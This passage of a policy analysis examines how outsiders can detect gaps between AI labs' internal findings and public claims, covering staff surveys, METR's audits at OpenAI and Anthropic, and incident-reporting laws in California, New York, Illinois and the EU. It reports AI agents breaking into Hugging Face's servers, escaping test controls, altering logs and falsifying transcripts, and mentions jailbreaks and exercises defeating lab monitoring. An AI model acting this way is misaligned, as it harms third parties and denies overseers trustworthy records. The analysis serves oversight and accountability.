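A retest can also find a danger that the developer never mentioned. The best example so far is the British institute's August 2026 report on Anthropic's Mythos 5. But a retest can't establish what the developer already knew. Google may have measured a similar cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash before releasing it, or may never have tested for it. Outsiders also can't retest a model that a lab keeps for internal use, or reproduce a lab's internal conditions if it turns off safeguards, as OpenAI did in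 the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Surveying the staff

Employees have seen at least some of a lab's internal findings. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) shows how a survey can compare their views with the public's. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

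The difference is large, but it concerns capability rather than risk, and it doesn't show that the staff had private evidence. Some had probably seen unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI lab, and perhaps more likely to answer a survey about AI progress. Comparing the staff with AI researchers at universities would help separate these explanations, since both groups follow the field but only the staff see the lab's internal results. Anthropic also published the figures itself, so they're hardly evidence of concealment.

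A survey on risk would have to ask about things that staff have seen as well as what they fear. Useful questions might include:

- In the past year, have you seen a test result or incident that contradicts something the company told the public about one of its models?
- Was the public statement too reassuring or too alarming?
- Did you tell a manager, and did the company correct the statement?
- How would you rate the catastrophic risk from the company's current models, on the scale it uses in its own reports?
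- How likely is it that one of the company's models will break into an outside system in the next 12 months?

The first three questions could reveal a gap directly. The fourth would test a published rating, such as Anthropic's "low", against the views of the people who work on the models. Researchers could also put the last question to outside experts, then score both sets of forecasts a year later. Each question should name a period and a kind of event, because answers to "Are you worried about AI?" could refer to today's models or those of 2035. METR faulted Anthropic's earlier survey on model use for its small sample and coarse questions, and those concerns apply here too.

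Employees may fear losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement. An outside organization should therefore run the survey, collect no names or device data, and publish results only for groups of at least about 20 people. It should avoid asking employees to describe incidents, because a few details could identify both the incident and the person who reported it.

Even so, some people won't trust a promise of anonymity. Randomized response, a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them even if someone obtains their answers. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering the first question. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or a coin toss, but researchers can still work out the total:

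true share = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 100%

If 56% of 400 employees answer "yes", about 12% have seen a contradiction. The protection widens the estimate's margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. The method therefore suits a whole company better than a safety team of 30.

People who don't respond also make the result less certain. If a lab has 500 employees, 400 answer, and 12% of those have seen a contradiction, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%, depending on what the other 100 would have said, even before allowing for the margin of error. A high response rate requires the lab's cooperation, which a lab with something to hide is unlikely to offer. Without it, researchers would have to find current and former employees themselves, and those with a grievance might be the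 most willing to talk.

### Which checks reveal what a lab knew

A well-run staff survey is the best of these checks for learning what a lab knew, because it reaches people who have read the test results. Comparing what a lab tells different audiences ranks second. Most filings are too vague to help, but if a lab tells investors about a specific failure, someone there must have known of it by the filing date. Retesting comes third because it can prove a public claim wrong without showing that anyone at the lab had noticed the error. Comparing what a lab promised to publish with what it published comes last, because a lab can fail to publish an assessment whatever the assessment found.

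Checking whether a lab kept its promises is the most useful of these checks for judging its conduct. Anyone can confirm that a system card lacks a promised section, whereas a survey depends on what employees remember and are willing to report.

Researchers could learn more from these methods by using the results of one to make another more specific. If a retest found that a model often tampers with its own logs, they could ask the lab's staff in a survey whether they had seen that behavior before the launch. If several said yes, a regulator or a court would know which result to ask for, and that the lab should have had it by the launch date.

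## Auditors with access inside the company

An auditor inside a lab can ask for a particular test result without waiting for a court. Financial auditors already read a company's confidential records and publish an opinion on its accounts, while most of the records stay confidential. An AI auditor could check a safety claim in the same way, such as "all internal test runs are monitored", which resembles one of the assurances that California attributes to OpenAI.

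### Testing one claim

The auditor and the lab first have to agree in writing on what the claim means. "Monitored" could mean that a person watches each run live, that software reads the transcript afterward, or only that someone could read it. "Test runs" might leave out training runs, which is where OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. Suppose they agree the claim means that monitoring software read the full transcript of every test and training run within a day between July and September. The auditor should choose the months after they have ended, because Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that employees perform better when they expect an audit.

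Next, the auditor needs a complete list of runs. The monitoring system can't supply one because it has no record of the runs it missed. The auditor can get a better list from records the lab keeps for other reasons, such as the logs of the scheduler that assigns runs to machines, or the bills for computing time. Suppose a lab's scheduler shows 40,000 runs and its monitoring system shows 39,600. That gap is enough to make the claim that the lab monitors every run false. If 380 of the missing runs happened during an outage and one team had switched off monitoring for the other 20, the 20 deserve more attention.

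The auditor also has to find out whether the monitoring records are sound, and can do this by opening a random sample. Suppose 300 records are all in order. The highest share of faulty records that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If more than 1% of the 39,600 runs were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty runs less than one time in 20. But 1% is nearly 400 runs, and samples often miss rare failures. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs for break-ins in July 2026. If five runs in a set that size had gone unmonitored, a sample of 300 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them, and the auditor would have to check 45% of the runs to have a 95% chance. To verify a claim about "all" runs, the auditor therefore needs to compare the two lists in full by computer. The auditor can reserve sampling for checking the quality of the records, and examine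 tests with reduced safeguards more closely.

Transcripts can be wrong too. Greenblatt reports that in the July incident at OpenAI, agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, making one command look like another. An auditor should compare some transcripts with network logs that the agents could not have edited.

A monitor can also read every run and still miss important problems. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in which staff spent three weeks trying to defeat a lab's internal monitoring, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Both times they found new vulnerabilities. If an auditor finds similar vulnerabilities, the lab's claim that it monitors every run may be true but more reassuring than it should be.

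The auditor should then interview staff separately and ask each person how they would start an unmonitored run. The auditor should choose whom to interview from the staff list, because the lab is unlikely to volunteer a team that switched off its monitoring. Evidence against the lab's claim about monitoring is most likely to be in outage reports, approved exceptions and complaints in staff messages.

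For the invented lab, the auditor might publish the conclusion that the claim is false as worded, that monitoring covered 99% of scheduled runs, that at most about 1% of the monitoring records are faulty (with 95% confidence), and that the auditor could not check machines outside the scheduler. The conclusion should also have an expiry date, because the lab may change its software the following week.

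### Claims, standards and levels of assurance

The fullest proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It defines auditing as using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against standards. These standards include the developer's own policies, regulations and industry best practice.

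Auditors can check whether a lab's public claims are accurate or whether its safety practices are adequate, and the two checks can give opposite results. A lab that admits to monitoring only half its runs passes the first check but may fail the second. Another lab might monitor 99% of its runs, more than any competitor, and still fail the first because it claimed to monitor all of them. Only the first check measures the gap between what a lab knows and what it tells the public, but a lab that knows it faces only that check has a reason to claim very little.

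Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe one system. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and propose it as the starting point for all frontier developers. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company. Auditors take still less for granted at AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither of which is feasible yet. At AAL-4, they could rule out material deception by the company.

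Auditors get more access at higher levels, which can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. For the monitoring claim, an AAL-1 auditor might have to accept the lab's list of runs. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list with the scheduler's records and question the engineers. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would need some way to be sure that the lab had no second scheduler.

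Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates to carry out these audits, so they are not neutral about the demand for them. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that verification should come first. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too "high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. Most current claims are that vague, but the objection applies less to auditing the specific ones. An auditor who insists on a written definition would also force a lab either to make a vague claim precise or to admit that it can't.

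### What METR could see at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR has done the two best-documented studies inside frontier labs. At OpenAI, two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research studied the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. At Anthropic, a team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), this access gave six people company equipment, workspace and internal tools. The table's dates and resources for the Anthropic work come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

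| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, July 29 to August 16 | August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Question | What the agents did and why, mostly from July 7 to 13 | How fast the models are improving, and how much of that is due to AI |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | About 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use |
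| What the company could redact | Any non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work | Any non-public information |
| What it did redact | Some details, and all but 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |

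Anthropic's terms look more generous in the October coverage than in METR's report. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto publication, and EconoTimes described a right to redact "certain sensitive findings". But METR wrote in November that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

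The terms also vary between reports. On October 20, five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review of another part of the company's risk report, and Anthropic did have the power to veto that review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR (2026), the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the report but had no editorial control.

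Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests). The evaluators found ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard on almost any subject), and the companies used the results to strengthen them. Such a test shows how well a filter works, but an auditor looking for a gap between what a lab knew and what it told the public would also need the lab's own earlier tests. Governments do have an advantage in publishing, as the UK institute's August report on Mythos 5 showed.

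### A gap that METR found

The work at Anthropic produced probably the closest thing in AI to the ExxonMobil comparison, a private and a public text from one company about the same question at the same time. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

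In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

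The public sentence was not false. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and according to Brinsa, the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence omitted the company's doubt about the estimate, which readers would have wanted to know about because a warning threshold was so close. The omission was small, but no outsider could have found it from the public report alone.

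Even with months of access, METR could not precisely estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analyzing the benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If an auditor with that much access can be this uncertain, some differences between a lab's internal and public estimates will be honest disagreements about how to interpret the same data.

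### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company, and inside it only for as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with such ties.

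The objection about money is easier to answer. METR runs on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from frontier labs' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the labs. The $400,000 in credits for the OpenAI investigation is a lot for three people, but METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months and could have paid for the computing itself.

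In a footnote to the OpenAI report, the investigators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. Few auditors are this candid, and the footnote is better evidence than shared offices that concern about future access can influence what auditors publish.

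METR's findings are the best evidence against Gyges's suspicion that Anthropic embedded METR to evade oversight. In May 2026 METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic then gave it more access. A company trying to evade oversight probably wouldn't have let METR publish that a warning threshold may have been crossed. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can remove its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

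Financial auditing has a long history of this conflict. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to expose. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also recommend standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors.

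In a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues changed how factories obtained their pollution audits. Normally a factory hired and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a common pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported far fewer dirty factories as clean, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, where only a few groups have the expertise.

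### Scope and secrets

An auditor can answer its assigned question well and still miss a more important one. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation. The scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how the company had investigated and planned to respond. Those parts would show what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not count as confirmation of it.

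In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Looking for gaps between what a lab knows and what it tells the public would involve reviewing this. METR had come closer in March, when it read the unredacted version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the redactions in its review (METR, 2026).

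The usual remedy is to publish the scope and who set it, as METR did in both cases. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to widen the scope when they find something. For serious incidents, METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder.

Labs reply that every extra person with access is another way for secrets to leak, and this worry has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

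Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting who on their team knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Working on the lab's own machines, as METR did at Anthropic, also helps because the data need not leave the lab, but the lab could in principle see what the auditors search for. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site, or having an AI system summarize it.

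These measures protect secrets, but they don't help readers judge the auditor. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. When Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, readers lost the means to check METR as well as Anthropic. A second auditor who could read the unredacted report would restore some of that scrutiny without revealing anything to competitors.

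### Records the auditor never learns exist

The hardest objection to answer is that auditors can only examine what they know about. At OpenAI, the investigators planned a single two-day visit. In their first report they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report and eventually supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Those transcripts still lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and they were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

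OpenAI was cooperating, and the gaps in its data were probably accidental. A lab that wanted to hide a set of tests would not point out that they were missing. Auditors can miss even large deceptions. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in overseas accounts probably did not exist. For part of that time, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank.

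The lesson for AI is to get at least one record from someone the lab doesn't control. Many labs rent computing power, so an auditor could ask the cloud provider how much each project used and look for large amounts that the list of runs doesn't explain. This could reveal a month of hidden trials with thousands of agents, but not a test of a few hundred short conversations, which would use too little computing power to notice. Auditors can also give staff a private way to contact them, and have an executive sign a statement that the records are complete, so that a later discovery would expose a specific lie. None of this reaches the assurance of AAL-4. For now, auditors can honestly report that they found no contrary records, but not that none exist.

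### Which gaps an audit would find

| Form of gap | What the auditor would compare | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The claim and the complete records | Good if the claim is specific |
| Omission of a known finding | The private and public versions of a report | Good, though the lab may redact the finding again |
| Promise not kept | The policy in force and the lab's approvals and logs | Good |
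| Late disclosure | The date staff understood a result and the date the public heard | Good if staff messages are in scope |
| Overstated danger | Advertisements and test results | Good in principle, but only if the scope includes advertising |
| Different messages to different audiences | Statements to customers, investors and regulators | Poor, unless the auditor sees all of them |
| Shift of emphasis | The balance of internal and public documents | Poor, because no standard fixes how prominent a finding should be |

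Content analysis suits the last of these better. An auditor with access to the files could do the analysis or give researchers a random sample to analyze.

An audit would also miss beliefs that nobody wrote down. If Coxon is right that lab executives express more fear in private than in the press, the evidence is mostly in conversations, and an executive who chooses words carefully for journalists will probably do the same for an auditor.

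## Laws that require labs to publish or report what they find

METR worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies invited it. A law can require a lab to hand over information even if the lab would rather not invite anyone in. But the information will reveal a gap only if someone receives it and compares it with what the lab tells the public.

The table shows who could do that under each kind of duty in California's SB 53.

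| Duty | Who receives the information | Who can compare it with public claims |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Everyone | Anyone, though it contains promises rather than findings |
| Publish test results when releasing a model | Everyone | Anyone, but only from the lab's own summary |
| Summarize the risks of internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Officials with a specific need to know |
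| Report serious incidents | The same office, which can inform lawmakers and other agencies | Officials; the annual report contains only anonymous totals |
| Keep unredacted copies of published documents | Nobody, until an investigator or a court asks | The attorney general or a court |
| Protect employees who report problems | The attorney general, federal authorities or company managers | Whoever receives the report, and the employee |

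The required reports that come closest to a lab's internal findings have the fewest readers. The legislature intended this, finding that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports could contain information that would threaten public safety if made public.

### What labs must publish in California

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

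These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the lab decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does next, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally.

The law sets no standard for what a lab must promise on any of these subjects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this a "very light-touch approach". A lab can accept a high level of risk and still comply, as long as it describes that level and keeps to it. A lab can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, but it can also rewrite the promise. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and the law does not require the justification to be a good one. Until the lab publishes the new version,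 readers may rely on a commitment it has already dropped.

A developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

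This duty helps outsiders find a gap more than any other, because it makes dated test results public. But it applies only when a lab makes a model available for others to use. Anthropic has no plans to release its internal Model 2, so it may never have to publish a transparency report on it. The law also doesn't require a lab to update the report if it discovers a danger a month after launch, unless it also changes the model substantially.

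### What only the state sees

Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models used internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the committee's analysis, but legislators made them confidential while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns.

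The office can pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, but the law doesn't mention passing on the internal-use summaries. The office must review incident reports, but it doesn't have to review the summaries or compare them with anything. Suppose Anthropic had sent the state its private estimate from August 2026, in which it admitted that AI might have more than doubled the speed of its work. An official could have noticed that the public report omitted this possibility, but would have had no duty to check and no clear power to tell anyone.

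Labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too.

From 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report that anonymizes and combines details of the incidents it has reviewed. Even if that report becomes public, readers won't be able to use it to check a particular lab's assurances, because a total of 12 incidents could mean 12 at one lab or two at each of six.

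The five-year duty to keep records covers only the unredacted text of published documents, not test transcripts or logs, so it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from erasing its agents' messages when the company rebuilt its package service in July 2026.

### Why the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason is the law's four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

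| What counts as a critical safety incident | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury | The agents took code and credentials, and there were no reports of injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm | The known harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
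| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents tried to alter logs and falsified parts of some transcripts |

Only the fourth part was arguable. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not tampering with OpenAI's own records, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. It is harder to say whether the tampering showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. One could argue that it did, because agents that edit logs could hide something worse. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to raise their test score, and that nothing they did made mass casualties more likely.

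According to the committee's analysis, one of the concessions legislators made to opponents was to narrow the definition, limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could also have disputed whether the July attack met that test, but the case for reporting would have been stronger.

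A duty to report the attack would have added little, because OpenAI announced its part the day after discovering it, and SB 53 would have given the company until August 4. Reporting the escapes that an OpenAI team saw in late May would have mattered more. If they had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by about mid-June, a month before the attack.

### The changes OpenAI and the governor want

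Constantin (2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted the law to cover behavior that could get a model past another organization's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information", and to protect better against models getting around a lab's internal security.

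The proposed wording covers the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents downloaded private code, but it doesn't clearly cover the warning signs in May and June, when agents got past OpenAI's own controls rather than a third party's. Read literally, it would also leave out a case where an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and wipes the data without exposing any. A definition that included any unauthorized exit from a test environment would have covered the May and June warning signs, but the state would then receive many reports of trivial misconfigurations.

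OpenAI had already disclosed the July attack voluntarily, so a rule requiring such disclosures would change little for the company but would bind competitors that might have stayed silent. This is a plausible motive for OpenAI's request, but the rule would still be an improvement.

Newsom went further in November, after ordering a review with outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for wider incident reporting, state baseline standards, and independent testing during training and at release. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Independent testing would do the most to expose a gap between what a lab knows and what it tells the public, because someone outside the lab would see results before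 the lab had summarized them.

These proposals may not take effect for some time. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, so one that passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. An urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, could bring the date forward. California has enacted two laws on auditors, but neither requires labs to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

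### Employees who report a problem

An employee may know that a lab's finding contradicts its public claims even if no government official does. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken SB 53.

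SB 53's protection for reporting violations is more useful here than its protection for reporting dangers, because materially misleading statements violate the law. A safety researcher who sees a false assurance about catastrophic risk can report it without having to prove that anyone is in danger. Other employees can report the same violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, but they don't have SB 53's specific protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

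An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The court can order a losing company to pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. This makes it harder for officers and directors to claim later that they didn't know. If the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board in May had used such a channel, the company's directors would have heard of it by the end of August.

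Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law puts the burden of proof on the company, so "illusion" is too strong, but it does have real gaps. Legislators removed protections for contractors, who do some of the labs' testing. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR, so it wouldn't cover a current employee who made Jacob Coxon's allegations to the press.

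### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma for legislators. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on labs to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

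So far, California has mostly trusted labs' disclosures rather than verified them. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a lab or demand the test results behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but that is slow and usually begins after something has gone wrong. When California sued OpenAI over the July attack, it relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53.

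Singer and colleagues treat several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort reports by urgency. The July case supports their conclusion that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The writers are well informed but not detached. Since working on the report, one has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the labs' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

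Outsiders can't yet tell how well the law's confidential reporting works. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual incident report as due on January 1, 2027. Until then, the public won't know how many incidents, if any, labs reported in the law's first year.

The fines are also hard to judge. A lab can owe up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a breach of its own framework. A single fine of that size is trivial for a lab. But if a lab concealed 80 reportable incidents and a court counted each one separately, the fines could total up to $80 million, and the publicity could cost more.

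### New York and Illinois

Both states copied much of California's law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ in who can check the labs' reports. The table also includes the European Union, whose rules developed separately.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
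|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
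| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | Usually an outside evaluation; the Commission can also test models |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. Its most important addition is a new office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience reading confidential company reports than an emergency office does. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the December 2025 version,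 adds that the office would register developers and charge them fees to fund its work. If the office keeps those powers, it could ask for more detail as models change, without waiting for the legislature.

The fines shrank during negotiations. The original bill allowed up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

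Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. It is the only one of the three to require an independent audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the starting date as January 1, 2028. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that left the first chamber, the auditor could see the unredacted versions of everything the lab published under the act. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the lab could not make payment depend on the result. The lab would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, along with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report.

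In that version, the auditor also had to judge whether the lab had substantially complied with a section that includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To do this properly, an auditor would have to compare the lab's internal findings with its public claims. No other duty in the three state laws requires that comparison. The audit could still become a formality if auditors only confirm that the right documents exist.

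The engrossed Illinois bill gave a lab 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the lab learned facts that supported a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. California's reporting period starts when the lab discovers the incident. A lab whose staff saw the evidence but didn't recognize it could argue in California that it had discovered nothing, but that argument would be weaker under the Illinois bill.

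But a shorter reporting deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't require the event to be reported. The Illinois text used California's four-part definition almost word for word, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face as well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also closely tracked the definitions in New York's amended act. New York's act therefore probably has the same gap.

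### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that may pose "systemic risk". A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance some other way.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a company writes a framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before selling it in the EU. The office sees much more than the public does, because companies publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

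Companies have two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach can count as a serious incident even if nobody is injured, so OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the attack on Hugging Face. It could still have argued about how the code applies to a model not yet on the European market. If the rule applied, OpenAI would have had until about July 25 to report the attack.

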